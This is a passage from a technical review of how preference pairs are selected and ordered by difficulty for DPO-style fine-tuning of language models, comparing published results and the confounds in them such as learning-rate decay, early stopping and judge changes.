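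Pattnaik and colleagues also tested SPIN, a method that updates the reference model each round but doesn't rank pairs by difficulty. It always uses the best-rated response as the chosen one and a response from the previous round's model as the rejected one. On the same 5,000 prompts, the MT-Bench score rose from 6.70 after the first round to 7.03 after the second, and the Vicuna win rate from 85.6% to 90.0%. A third round added almost nothing. Repeated rounds can therefore help without a planned curriculum, although SPIN's pairs also change between rounds and probably get harder as the model's answers improve.

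In reviewing earlier work, Gao and colleagues similarly note that Curri-DPO got its positive results using multiple pairs per prompt and an updated reference model. They contrast Curri-DPO with a 2024 study by Kim and Lee, which sorted preference data by prompt length and attention score and found no clear benefit.

### Starting with the hard pairs

Reversing the schedule also tests whether the order matters, since both directions use the same pairs. Pattnaik and colleagues did this with Tulu-13B, training on (R1,R2) first and (R1,R4) last.

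| Training | MT-Bench | Vicuna | WizardLM | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO on (R1,R4) | 7.00 | 75.6% | 71.7% | 68.1% |
| Easy pairs first | 7.05 | 80.6% | 76.1% | 69.4% |
| Hard pairs first | 6.98 | 75.6% | 70.6% | 66.1% |

Easy-first training won on all four tests, but the individual leads are small. The 5-point lead on Vicuna is four questions out of 80, and the 5.5-point lead on WizardLM is 12 out of 218. The wins are consistent, though, and the 3.3-point lead on UltraFeedback comes from 1,000 prompts.

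Pattnaik and colleagues don't state whether the hard-first run updated its reference model. If it did, the direction of the schedule mattered, because three rounds with updated references were not enough to beat plain DPO on one pair per prompt. If it didn't, the comparison can't separate the effect of the direction from that of updating the reference model, the change that had the largest effect on the smaller models.

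Even if an easy-first run beats a hard-first run, that doesn't show that easy-first order is better than random order, because hard-first order could be worse than random. The hard-first model starts with near ties, and what it learns from them could interfere with later training. A run with three randomly filled rounds would be a more neutral comparison.

### Stages filled at random

*Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026), the revised version of Li and Zhang's grid study, includes this kind of control. Its "Random Curriculum" has nine stages, carries some pairs over from one stage to the next, and updates the reference model by the same KL rule as the ordered schedules. Only the assignment of pairs to stages is random. The AlpacaEval 2 figures below are length-controlled win rates.

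| Training | UltraFeedback: MT-Bench | UltraFeedback: Arena-Hard | UltraFeedback: AlpacaEval 2 | OpenAssistant: MT-Bench | OpenAssistant: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled DPO, random order | 7.98 | 33.1% | 26.4% | 7.55 | 28.8% |
| Random stages | 8.08 | 34.5% | 27.8% | 7.60 | 29.5% |
| Plain DPO | 8.15 | 35.2% | 28.6% | 7.68 | 30.5% |
| Sorted by prompt complexity | 8.12 | 35.9% | 29.3% | 7.65 | 30.8% |
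| Sorted by reward gap | 8.28 | 38.5% | 32.1% | 7.82 | 33.2% |

Sorting by reward gap beat random stages by 4.0 points on Arena-Hard with UltraFeedback and by 3.7 points with OpenAssistant. The standard deviation between runs was about one point, so these gains are unlikely to be noise. The best fixed path through the grid has the same nine stages as the control and beat it by 6.7 points with UltraFeedback.

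This is the strongest evidence that a gap-based order helps. Stages and reference updates seem to do little by themselves, since the random-stage run did slightly worse than plain DPO on every test. Li and colleagues suggest that random stages force the model to adjust to artificial shifts in the data without any benefit.

That seems to contradict the Curri-DPO results, where updating the reference had the largest effect. The amount of training may explain the difference. Each Curri-DPO round had only about 156 updates, so the model may have had room to move further from its starting point. Li and colleagues trained for the equivalent of three epochs on about 64,000 pairs, or roughly 3,000 updates, and by then moving further may have been less useful.

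The right unordered baseline is also uncertain. Li and colleagues describe pooled DPO as training on all pairs in random order, with more data than plain DPO, but they don't say how the two sets differ. If pooled DPO uses the same pairs as the schedules, the random stages did help a little, by 1.4 points on Arena-Hard. Gap ordering's lead over random stages doesn't depend on which baseline is used.

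The control also does not guarantee the same number of reference updates. The program checks the KL divergence every 100 steps and replaces the reference only if the model has drifted far enough. Easy pairs may cause faster drift, so the ordered runs may have updated their reference models more often or earlier. Updating the reference on a fixed schedule would have removed this difference.

Li and colleagues also report that their ordered run finished with a validation loss of 0.42, compared with 0.51 for the random-stage run. This adds little evidence that the order helped, because each reference update resets the loss, so two equally good models can have different losses if their references changed at different times.

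Li and colleagues tested the effect of label noise by flipping 20% of the labels at random. Plain DPO's MT-Bench score fell by 0.47, from 8.15 to 7.68, while the score of their best fixed path fell by 0.30, from 8.48 to 8.18. This matches the older finding that easy-first order is more useful when labels are noisy.

They attribute the smaller drop to the curriculum filtering out noise. This is doubtful because they measure difficulty by the absolute difference between the two scores, which stays the same when the labels are swapped. A flipped pair with a wide gap therefore remains in an early stage. A random-stage run on the noisy data would have helped identify the cause.

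### The same pairs, sorted and shuffled

Gao and colleagues provide the clearest evidence against an effect of order. Their sorted and shuffled runs gave similar results when both used only the easier pairs. This can be consistent with the random-stage control from Li and colleagues, who kept every pair. If sorting helps mostly by changing how the hardest pairs affect the model, it should help with the full dataset and do little once those pairs are removed. This is only one possible explanation, because the two groups sort by different measures.

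*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* compares these two cases by training Llama-3-8B with ordinary DPO on all of UltraFeedback, either in random order or from the widest rating gap to the narrowest. The sorted run did better on AlpacaEval 2. Neither run used extra pairs or reference updates, so this supports an effect of sorting. However, a third run that stopped before the 7,387 tied pairs also beat random order. The sorted run's advantage could come from learning the clear pairs first or from how it treats the ties at the end.

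Two of the losses that Dragomir and colleagues used for translation, CPO and ARPO, have no reference model, so reference updates can't affect them. CLewR also keeps the same pairs and number of epochs as the shuffled baseline. The next table gives BLEU scores for the two models other than Gemma2-9B, without and with the easy-to-hard order.

| Model and loss | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
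| Qwen2.5-7B, CPO | 27.7 → 30.1 | 31.7 → 36.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARPO | 30.4 → 31.6 | 32.1 → 36.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DPOP | 24.4 → 23.6 | 33.1 → 30.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B, CPO | 1.5 → 4.0 | 10.4 → 13.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B, ARPO | 33.5 → 34.5 | 35.9 → 38.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B, DPOP | 31.5 → 30.9 | 35.8 → 35.5 |

The order clearly mattered for CPO and ARPO, though the improvement for Llama3.1-8B with CPO means little because both versions translate very badly. With DPOP, the loss closest to DPO, the average BLEU score fell for all three general models in both translation directions. Several of these declines are smaller than the variation between runs.

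Both CPO and ARPO include a term that makes the model imitate the chosen translation, as in SFT. Some of the gain may therefore come from imitating translations in a better order, and that part of the gain would not carry over to plain DPO, which lacks this term.

Wang and colleagues' sorted runs on math problems also beat shuffled runs on the same pairs, by 0.4 to 1.9 points after one epoch.

### Stopping early as a form of filtering

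A sorted run can also look better than a shuffled one because of which checkpoint the developer keeps. Suppose a developer sorts 61,100 pairs from easy to hard and trains on them once, 64 at a time, which takes about 955 updates. If the win rate peaks at update 477 and the developer keeps that checkpoint, the model has trained on only the easiest 30,528 pairs.

Stopping the sorted run at update 477 has the same effect as setting a difficulty cutoff at 50% and deleting the harder pairs. A shuffled run stopped at the same update has seen a random half of the data, with the same mixture of easy and hard pairs as the whole. Keeping the best checkpoint from each run therefore lets the developer choose a difficulty cutoff for the sorted run only.

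A fair test of order would compare the sorted run at its peak with a shuffled run on the same easiest 50% of pairs. Gao and colleagues did essentially this, and most of the difference disappeared. If they had compared the sorted run's peak with shuffled training on all the pairs, the benefit of removing the harder pairs would have been wrongly attributed to the order.

The equivalence is exact only for a single pass. CLewR goes through the sorted list three times, and Dragomir and colleagues keep the checkpoint with the best validation performance from each run. If that checkpoint comes from halfway through the third epoch, the model has seen the easy pairs three times and the hard pairs twice. The hard pairs have less influence but are still in the training data.

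In Curri-DPO, stopping after the first round would mean training on only the (R1,R4) pairs. The three-pair schedule improved through its last round, so early stopping doesn't explain its result. The six-pair version peaked in its fourth round, and reporting only that peak would have meant leaving two of the six sets of pairs out of training.

### Smaller steps for the hardest pairs

An easy-to-hard run that uses every pair may still give the hardest ones little influence. They come last, and most developers lower the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, as training goes on. In a shuffled run, this affects easy and hard pairs equally on average.

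The effect is easy to calculate for a single pass through sorted data. If the learning rate falls in a straight line to zero, the hardest fraction $q$ of the pairs gets $q^2$ of the total learning rate. With cosine decay, where the rate follows half a cosine wave down to zero, the share is

$$q - \frac{\sin(\pi q)}{\pi}$$

The table ignores the short warm-up at the start of most runs.

| Part of the sorted data | Constant rate | Linear decay | Cosine decay |
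|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest quarter | 25% | 44% | 48% |
| Second quarter | 25% | 31% | 34% |
| Third quarter | 25% | 19% | 16% |
| Hardest quarter | 25% | 6% | 2% |
| Hardest tenth | 10% | 1% | 0.2% |

These shares only roughly indicate influence, since updates also depend on the gradients. But the studies in this section use Adam or close variants, which rescale the gradients, so step size depends heavily on the learning rate. With cosine decay, sorting pairs from easy to hard is therefore close to deleting the hardest tenth.

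*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* uses a cosine learning-rate schedule by default. The tied pairs make up about 12% of the data and came last in the sorted DPO run, so if one schedule covered the whole run, they received about 0.3% of the total learning rate. In random order they would have received about 12%. The sorted run could therefore have done better mostly because it nearly filtered out the tied pairs.

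The random-stage control has the same weakness. Li and colleagues warm up the learning rate over the first 10% of training, then decay it on a cosine schedule. If that schedule runs once across all the stages, sorting by reward gap gives the narrowest-gap third of the pairs about 7% of the learning rate summed over training, while random stages give them about 33%. The two runs would weight the same pairs very differently. This could also explain why sorting by prompt complexity gained so little, because it leaves the narrow-gap pairs spread throughout the run.

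In Curri-DPO, the learning rate may account for some of the gain from splitting the run into rounds. Pattnaik and colleagues use linear decay with a 10% warm-up. In a single ordered run, (R1,R4) would get about 51% of the learning rate summed over all steps, (R1,R3) 37% and (R1,R2) 12%. If the schedule restarts each round, each set gets a third. If it did not restart, the hard-first comparison would also be affected, because the near ties would get the 51%.

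Learning-rate decay can also make a curriculum look worse than it is. If hard pairs teach useful distinctions once the model has learned the clear ones, an easy-to-hard schedule with decay presents those pairs when the learning rate is lowest. With a constant learning rate, the same schedule would do better if the hard pairs are useful and worse if they are harmful.

Gao and colleagues raised or lowered the learning rate for the entire run, which leaves each pair's relative weight unchanged, so their test doesn't show whether the order or the weighting helps. Comparing sorted and shuffled runs at a constant learning rate, or restarting the learning-rate schedule at every stage, would separate the two effects.

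### Evidence from other kinds of training

Experiments outside preference pairs also give mixed results. In Li, Chen and Lu's GRPO experiments on math problems, sorting the problems once raised accuracy by less than a point. Li and colleagues also applied their grid to GRPO on UltraFeedback, and their best fixed path raised the Arena-Hard score from 37.5% to 40.8%. However, they report no random-stage run for GRPO.

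*Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics* (Ding and Ye, 2026) compares schedules for supervised fine-tuning on three reasoning tasks, using a 1.5B model and the same data budget each time. The "mixed" schedule follows the easy-to-hard order but replaces half the examples at each stage with random ones.

| Task | Easy to hard | Mixed | Random |
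|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 20.5% | 19.0% | 16.4% |
| Math problems | 35.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% |
| Code | 58.0% | 58.2% | 60.7% |

A different schedule won on each task. Ding and Ye explain this by how much training at one level of difficulty helps at another. If $g_i$ and $g_j$ are the gradients of the loss at levels $i$ and $j$, a small step on level $j$ changes the loss at level $i$ by about $-\eta\, g_i^\top g_j$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. They divide the improvement by what the same step size would achieve by training on level $i$ directly:

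$$\text{Re}(i,j) = \frac{g_i^\top g_j}{g_i^\top g_i}$$

A value of 1 means that training on level $j$ helps level $i$ as much as training on level $i$ itself, and a negative value means that it hurts level $i$. In Sudoku, training on the hardest puzzles kept reducing the loss on easier ones, so the model lost little by moving to harder puzzles. In math and code, the transfer was much weaker, and returning to easier examples was more useful.

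The same calculation suggests that exact ties are a poor last stage for DPO. At the start of training, or just after a reference update, every pair has a weight of 0.5, so swapping a pair's labels reverses its gradient. If ties are labeled at random, their gradients cancel on average, and the expected transfer to the easy pairs is zero. Pairs with narrow gaps that reflect real differences in quality could still transfer well, and measuring $\text{Re}$ between wide-gap and narrow-gap pairs would show whether they do.

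## Why opposite selections both report gains

Gao and colleagues keep the pairs with the lowest validation loss, while Qi and colleagues keep those with the smallest implicit reward margins. Both report improvements over training on all the data. This is surprising because the two rules select from opposite ends of the same kind of ranking.

### One kind of ranking

A pair's validation loss under a scoring model is $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the pair's margin under that model. The loss is 0.13 at a margin of 2, 0.69 at 0 and 2.13 at −2. Because the loss falls as the margin rises, sorting pairs from lowest to highest loss also sorts them from largest to smallest margin.

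If both groups scored the same 1,000 pairs with the same model, Gao and colleagues would keep the 500 pairs with the largest margins, and Qi and colleagues would keep the 100 with the smallest. The two sets would not overlap, and neither group would use the 400 pairs in between.

Gao's group averages the losses from three scoring models, which changes the order slightly by moving inconsistent pairs down the ranking. A pair with margins of 2, 0 and −2 has an average margin of 0 but an average loss of 0.98, the same as a pair with a steady margin of about −0.5. This effect is much too small to reverse the ranking.

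### Whose margin it is

The two groups take their margins from different models. Gao and colleagues start their scoring models from the same SFT model they later train, and train them on half of the dataset that the scoring models help to score. Qi and colleagues use a separate Llama-3-8B model that has already finished preference training.

The model family seems to matter little. Qi's group got nearly the same results with margins from Gemma-2-2B and its chat version, even though the chat version was also the starting point for the reward model they trained.

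The scoring model's training data may matter more. Suppose a dataset consistently favors brief answers, but an outside model has learned to score detailed ones higher. A scoring model trained on half of the dataset will learn to favor brevity and give these pairs large margins. The outside model will give them negative margins, so both selection rules would keep the same pairs.

This could also explain a conflict with Deng and colleagues, who found that training on the most negative margins did far worse than training on random pairs. Qi and colleagues rank negative margins first, yet their selection beat random pairs on UltraFeedback. It also beat them for reward models trained on the helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues that Deng's group used, with 70.5% accuracy compared with 68.0%.

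Deng's group trained its scoring model on 2,000 random pairs from the dataset, so a very negative margin meant a label contradicted others in the same dataset. In Qi's experiments, it meant a label contradicted an outside model, which could be wrong. Deng's group also made a more extreme selection, taking only 2% to 3% of each dataset. None of these studies scored the same dataset both ways, so this explanation is untested.

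### The 10% version of Selective DPO

The two selections also differ in size, with Gao and colleagues keeping 50% of UltraFeedback and Qi and colleagues keeping 10%. Qi's group tested Selective DPO as a baseline, under the name SDPO, but kept 10% of the data for every selection method, so SDPO trained on a fifth of the share that Gao's group used. This difference complicates the comparison of the two rules, because Gao's group had found that keeping too few pairs hurts performance.

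The baseline may also be a different method. In their appendix, Qi and colleagues describe SDPO as avoiding unstable gradients by favoring pairs with a large policy margin and low reward-model uncertainty. A large policy margin corresponds to a low validation loss, but Gao and colleagues don't use reward-model uncertainty to select pairs, and they say they aim to match the difficulty of the data to the model's capacity.

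As run, SDPO did no better than a random 10% subset in DPO training. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was equal on SHP and 0.5 to 2.1 points lower on the other three datasets. In reward-model training, it beat the random subset on all four datasets, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. These results show that this version of the baseline was weak at 10%, but they don't show how Selective DPO would have done at 50%.

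A small share of easy pairs can still work well. Deng and colleagues used several methods to select 6,000 pairs, about 10% of each dataset, and trained two versions of Llama-3-8B on them. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The "own-model" pairs contain the Instruct version's responses to UltraFeedback prompts.

| Training pairs | SFT version, UltraFeedback | Instruct version, UltraFeedback | SFT version, own-model pairs | Instruct version, own-model pairs |
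|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 9.61% | 22.92% | 9.61% | 22.92% |
| Random 10% | 12.33% | 22.74% | 11.58% | 31.51% |
| Similar IFD scores | 13.93% | 28.19% | 11.12% | 34.95% |
| Widest reward gaps | 16.61% | 26.28% | 21.11% | 35.10% |
| Largest implicit margins | 19.33% | 29.71% | 18.88% | 33.71% |
| Gap and margin combined | 19.53% | 30.03% | 21.67% | 36.36% |
| All pairs | 17.32% | 28.64% | 19.92% | 32.31% |

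Selecting the pairs with the largest margins beat random selection by 2 to 7 points, using the same share of pairs as Qi and colleagues. The share alone therefore doesn't determine whether selecting the largest or the smallest margins works.

The table also shows gains from a second kind of hard pair, in which the two responses have similar IFD (instruction-following difficulty) scores. IFD is a perplexity-based score for a response given its prompt, and Deng and colleagues use these pairs to represent the view that hard pairs are valuable. For the Instruct version, they beat random pairs by 5.5 points on UltraFeedback and 3.4 points on the own-model data, but they made little difference for the SFT version. Responses with similar IFD scores can still differ in quality, so this group could include many pairs with an obvious winner.

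### What a random subset achieves

The gains differ greatly in size when measured against a random subset. In Qi and colleagues' DPO experiments, the model started from a length-controlled win rate of just 2.6%. A random 10% of the pairs produced 91% to 95% as much improvement as the selected 10%, so almost any sample of pairs would have produced most of the gain in this setup.

Selection mattered much more in Deng's experiments. For the SFT version trained on UltraFeedback, a random 10% of pairs added 2.7 points, while the pairs with the largest margins added 9.7. The evidence for selecting large margins is therefore stronger than the evidence for the opposite rule, at least for training with DPO on UltraFeedback.

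Gao and colleagues compare their selected pairs with the full dataset, but not with a random half. In the SamS experiments, training on a random half of each batch did slightly worse than training on the whole batch, so training on less data is unlikely to explain Selective DPO's gains.

### Length at both ends

The implicit margin is a sum over tokens, so long responses can reach extreme values in either direction. Selecting pairs from either end can therefore favor long responses, and a judge biased toward long answers might then give higher scores to models trained on either selection.

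On UltraFeedback, Qi and colleagues' selection raised the raw win rate by 2.7 points over the full dataset but did not change the length-controlled rate, so length accounts for the whole gain. On Skywork and RLHFlow, the selection still gained 2.4 and 1.1 points after controlling for length.

Length accounts for less of the gain from Selective DPO. Correcting for it reduces the lead over plain DPO by only about 30%.

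Deng and colleagues got better results without making answers longer. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds on its own new responses, keeping 5,000 of the 20,000 pairs in each round. The final model had a length-controlled win rate of 48.5%, compared with 44.5% when they used all the pairs, and its answers were about 3% shorter on average.

### How far judges and models agree

Which pairs count as easy often depends on whether they are measured by reward gap or implicit margin. Deng and colleagues found a weak correlation between the two measures on UltraFeedback and on their other datasets. Pairs with large positive margins had a wide range of reward gaps, including strongly negative ones. A gap can be negative here because the reward model that computed it did not label the pairs.

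External reward models can also disagree. Deng's group found that some pairs selected for their wide gaps under one reward model were ambiguous under another, similarly accurate one.

Each measure can also fail on a particular dataset. Using reward gaps from an outside model, Deng and colleagues selected sets of 2,000 pairs and trained Llama-3.2-3B on them, as they had done with implicit margins. These are the win rates:

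| Training pairs | Summaries | Dialogue | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most positive reward gaps | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| Reward gaps near zero | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| Most negative reward gaps | 22.0% | 69.8% | 25.8% |
| Most positive implicit margins | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |

For summaries, choosing pairs with wide reward gaps worked far better than choosing pairs with large margins. Large margins worked better for dialogue, and Deng's group suggests this was because the reward model was unfamiliar with the kinds of preferences in that data.

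Much of the disagreement about hard pairs comes from measures that put different pairs at the hard end:

| Measure | What it requires | Pairs at the hard end |
|---|---|---|
| Reward gap from the judge that set the labels | The original scores | Near ties |
| Signed reward gap from another judge | A separate reward model | Labels that this judge disputes |
| Validation loss | Scoring models trained on the dataset | Labels that the rest of the data does not predict |
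| Signed margin from an outside model | A finished model and its SFT checkpoint | Labels that this model disputes |
| Absolute margin | The same two models | Pairs on which the model has no clear preference |

### Four pairs

A small example shows how selections from opposite ends can both be useful. Suppose the reward gap and the implicit margin are on the same scale, where 4 is large and 0.4 is small. The dataset has four pairs:

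| Chosen and rejected responses | Reward gap | Implicit margin | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct egg-boiling time and a fact about protein | 4 | 4 | 0.02 |
| A correct medical answer and a fluent but wrong one | 4 | 0.4 | 0.51 |
| Two good answers, of which only the chosen one has a bulleted list | 0.4 | 4 | 0.02 |
| Two correct egg-boiling times | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.51 |

The two pairs with the lowest validation loss are the egg-and-protein pair and the bulleted-list pair. The two with the smallest margins are the medical pair and the egg-boiling-time pair. These selections share no pairs, but each contains one pair with a clear winner and one near tie. Selecting by reward gap would keep both clear pairs.

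If the gap and the margin were unrelated in a real dataset, the large-margin and small-margin halves would contain equally many wide-gap pairs. A weak correlation therefore helps explain why opposite selection rules need not have opposite effects, but not why either should beat training on all the data.

The medical pair's wide gap and small margin suggest that it is clearly labeled but not yet learned, so training on it could teach the model something new.

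A small margin supports this reading more strongly when it is measured after some preference training. Before that training, it may only mean that the model hasn't seen similar comparisons. If the margin is still small after the model has trained on half of the dataset, as in Gao and colleagues' method, the pair may require knowledge that the model lacks. The judge could also be confidently wrong, in which case the pair is mislabeled despite its wide gap.

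Large margins are similarly ambiguous. The scoring model has learned to separate the egg-and-protein pair, but a fresh copy of the SFT model starts with a margin of zero, so the pair may still be useful for training it even if it is redundant for the scoring model.

### Subtracting the margin from the gap

The published version of *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for LLM Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the contradictory advice on pair selection to measures that rely on a single margin. Its own score, "alignment potential", is the reward gap minus the implicit margin.

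The idea follows from the formula for the best policy in DPO. For that policy, the implicit margin of every pair equals the true reward gap. A reward model's gap can therefore serve as a target, and the difference between the target and the current margin shows how much the model still has to learn. In practice, Huang, Wu and colleagues compute

$$M_{AP} = \frac{|r_w - r_l|}{s_r} - \alpha\,\frac{|a_w - a_l|}{s_a}$$

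The reward model scores the chosen response $r_w$ and the rejected response $r_l$, and the responses' average log-probabilities per token are $a_w$ and $a_l$. Dividing $|r_w - r_l|$ by $s_r$ and $|a_w - a_l|$ by $s_a$, their standard deviations across the dataset, puts the two differences on a common scale.

The constant $\alpha$ balances the two parts of the combined score. When $\alpha$ is near zero, the score ranks pairs almost entirely by reward gap, and when it is large, the score favors pairs with small margins. Huang's group considered values from 0.25 to 5 and used different ones for different models and datasets. Tuning this constant, which the single measures lack, may account for some of the combined score's advantage.

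In the test on 40% subsets, selecting for wide reward gaps alone and selecting for small absolute margins alone both beat random selection, but the combined score beat both. Selecting for wide gaps favors easy pairs and selecting for small margins favors hard ones, but the two rules are compatible because they use different measures. The combined score also did best with a different reward model, and when DPO replaced SimPO for training Gemma.

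Huang, Wu and colleagues then applied the score to data that the model helped create. Starting from 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, the model wrote new prompts and answered each one five times, and a reward model picked the best and worst answers. They added 10,000 of these pairs to the original 10,000. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Added pairs | Llama-3-8B, DPO | Llama-3-8B, SimPO | Gemma-2-9B, DPO | Gemma-2-9B, SimPO |
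|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.80% | 28.45% | 54.00% | 56.90% |
| 10,000 more from UltraFeedback prompts | 42.67% | 35.75% | 62.56% | 66.43% |
| New pairs with the widest gaps | 39.97% | 41.12% | 63.32% | 66.78% |
| New pairs with the highest alignment potential | 42.82% | 43.76% | 63.88% | 66.85% |

Including the margin gave better results than using the reward gap alone in all four settings, by 2.6 to 2.9 points on Llama but by less than a point on Gemma. The experiments didn't include a random selection of the new pairs, so the results don't show how much the selection helped beyond the effect of adding new prompts.

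### Treating both as evidence for the label

Deng and colleagues combine the same two kinds of information differently. Their method, BeeS, treats a large reward gap and a large implicit margin as independent evidence that the label is correct. It converts each value $m_i$ into a probability:

$$p_i = \frac{\text{clip}(m_i, L, U)-L}{U-L}$$

The clip function replaces values below $L$ with $L$ and values above $U$ with $U$. Deng's group sets $L$ to −2 and chooses $U$ from the distribution of the data. With one reward model and one implicit margin, the combined probability is

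$$P = \frac{p_1p_2}{p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

If $U$ is 6, a value of 4 becomes a probability of 0.75, and a value of 0.4 becomes 0.3. A value of 2 becomes the neutral probability of 0.5, so a gap or margin near zero counts as evidence against the label. A value of −2 or lower makes the combined probability zero unless the other value is at or above the upper limit.

Applied to the four example pairs, with equal weights in the alignment potential, the two scores give different rankings:

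| Pair | Alignment potential | BeeS probability |
|---|---|---|
| Egg-boiling time and protein | 0 | 0.90 |
| Correct and wrong medical answers | 3.6 | 0.56 |
| Only one answer with a bulleted list | −3.6 | 0.56 |
| Two correct egg-boiling times | 0 | 0.16 |

BeeS ranks the egg-and-protein pair first because the reward gap and the implicit margin both support its label. Alignment potential ranks the medical pair first because the model has the most left to learn from it. Both methods favor a wide reward gap, but BeeS favors a large implicit margin and alignment potential favors a small one.

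The timing of the measurement may again explain why both can work. Huang, Wu and colleagues measure with the model they plan to train, before its preference training begins. Deng and colleagues measure with a small model that has already trained on some of the dataset, so a small margin suggests that the label may not fit the rest of the data.

In Deng's 10% experiments, BeeS beat the better of its two components in all four settings, but only by 0.2 to 1.3 points. Its larger advantage is avoiding the worst failures of either measure. On summaries, selecting pairs with large implicit margins gave a win rate of 30.8%, while BeeS reached 83.3%. On dialogue, BeeS reached 90.3%, close to the 92.3% from implicit margins alone.

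Selecting only the clearest pairs can still cause problems. When Deng's group trained on 6,000 large-gap or large-margin pairs for two epochs with $\beta$ at 0.01, two models sometimes produced repeated or chaotic text, and their win rates on AlpacaEval 2 fell by more than 10 points. The group usually set $\beta$ to 0.1, which keeps the model closer to its starting point.

### Newer proposals

Recent methods also use more than a single cutoff. *RMO* (Ru, Huang and Zhang, 2026) tracks reward margins to filter out ambiguous and noisy pairs, then mixes pairs with different margins within each batch. Sorting from easy to hard instead groups pairs with similar margins. *RMO* also adds a loss term that encourages wider margins. The full method improved win rates over DPO and SimPO, but that result alone does not separate the effect of mixed batches from those of the filter and the loss term.

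In *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, Lee, Kim and colleagues consider both the quality of the responses and how much that quality varies. A reward gap alone cannot distinguish a pair rated 9 and 6 from one rated 5 and 2. Both have a gap of 3, but only the first gives the model a good response to learn from.

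## How far the results carry across models, data and judges

The people who proposed each method measured most of the gains described so far. Pang and colleagues have since retrained Selective DPO, and Zhang and colleagues have rerun Curri-DPO and the alignment-potential score, each to compare with their own method. These results are the closest thing to independent replication, though neither group had much reason to tune a competitor's method as carefully as its own.

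### Selective DPO under a different judge

The table compares Selective DPO with plain DPO on AlpacaEval 2, giving the length-controlled win rate first and the raw win rate second. The last two columns show how many points Selective DPO gained or lost, first in the rerun and then in the test by Gao and colleagues.

| Model and data | DPO, rerun | Selective DPO, rerun | Change, rerun | Change, original |
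|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, UltraFeedback | 9.37% / 16.77% | 8.85% / 30.43% | −0.5 / +13.7 | +6.7 / +9.8 |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 5.14% / 4.72% | 3.91% / 5.47% | −1.2 / +0.8 | +12.0 / +16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, UltraFeedback | 2.38% / 3.60% | 3.12% / 5.59% | +0.7 / +2.0 | – |
| Llama-3-8B, Argilla | 2.90% / 12.17% | 3.59% / 5.22% | +0.7 / −7.0 | – |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, own-model pairs | 19.53% / 20.25% | 3.25% / 1.12% | −16.3 / −19.1 | – |

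Selective DPO's large gains on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B became small deficits after length correction. These deficits are weak evidence that Selective DPO is worse, because the standard errors on Llama-3-8B were 1.3 points for DPO and 1.8 for Selective DPO. The raw gain on that model, however, is far too large to be noise.

On Arena-Hard, the original leads of 8.2 points on Llama-3-8B and 6.6 on Mistral-7B shrank to 0.1 and 0.2. On MT-Bench, Selective DPO scored slightly below plain DPO with both models.

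Selective DPO's raw result on Mistral-7B is uncertain. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* reports it as 5.47% in the main results, the same as SimPO, but as 3.73% in an appendix, which is below plain DPO.

### What changed between the two tests

The most obvious difference is the judge. Gao and colleagues' original comparison used GPT-4 Turbo, while Pang and colleagues' rerun used GPT-4.1 to save money. The plain DPO results help show how much this matters, because both comparisons used the same DPO models. Gao and colleagues copied the DPO scores from Meng and colleagues' paper, and the rerun tested new answers from the models that Meng's group had released. The length-controlled win rate fell from 18.2% to 9.37% on Llama-3-8B and from 15.1% to 5.14% on Mistral-7B.

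With the new judge, the Llama model's raw win rate rose slightly, from 15.5% to 16.77%, and its Arena-Hard score rose from 15.9% to 20.4%, so the new judge was not simply harsher. Different generation settings may also have affected the scores, for example by making the Llama model's answers longer.

SimPO also lost its lead over plain DPO. It had led by 3.8 points on Llama-3-8B and 6.4 on Mistral-7B after length correction, but in the rerun it trailed by 2.6 and 0.8. SimPO does not select or order pairs by difficulty, so the new test conditions probably explain some of Selective DPO's lost advantage too.

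The judge can't be the whole explanation, because the math scores also differ and no language model judges them. On GSM8K, the two papers report nearly the same score for Mistral-7B trained with plain DPO, 30.4% and 30.5%. For Selective DPO, the original score was 14.5% and the rerun's was 28.5%. On Llama-3-8B, Selective DPO originally scored 6 points below plain DPO, but in the rerun the two tied at 52.5%. The retrained models must differ from the originals in some way. The rerun didn't reproduce the large gains in chat or the severe loss in math.

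The learning rate is one possible cause. Gao and colleagues tried five rates for Selective DPO on each of these models and chose $10^{-6}$ for both. Pang and colleagues say they followed the original setup but don't list the rate they used for Selective DPO on these two models. Their own method worked best on Mistral-7B at one fifth of Gao and colleagues' rate. If they also used that lower rate for Selective DPO, it could have weakened both the benefits and the side effects of Selective DPO.

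The difficulty scores are a less likely cause in the main comparison, because the rerun used the validation losses that Gao's group had released. Those losses came from the same model families, and the rerun started from the same SFT versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

The Llama-3-8B-Instruct run differs because its pairs contain that model's own responses, while the released losses are for the original UltraFeedback responses. Pang and colleagues don't explain how they scored the new pairs. If they matched the old losses to the new pairs by prompt, the ranking would be a poor measure of how difficult the new pairs were.

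But even a random ranking shouldn't do this much damage. A raw win rate of 1.12% is about nine wins on 805 prompts, which looks more like a model that has stopped producing usable answers. Some of Deng's models produced chaotic text with $\beta$ at 0.01, the value normally used for Selective DPO. With $\beta$ at 0.1, easy pairs improved the same Instruct model. The collapse is a reason for caution with this setup, but it is weak evidence against selecting easy pairs in general.

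### When the raw and corrected win rates disagree

On Llama-3-8B with UltraFeedback, Selective DPO nearly doubled plain DPO's raw win rate but fell slightly behind after length correction. This can happen because the raw win rate combines the judge's view of the content with its response to length. A simplified version of the correction treats the two as separate terms:

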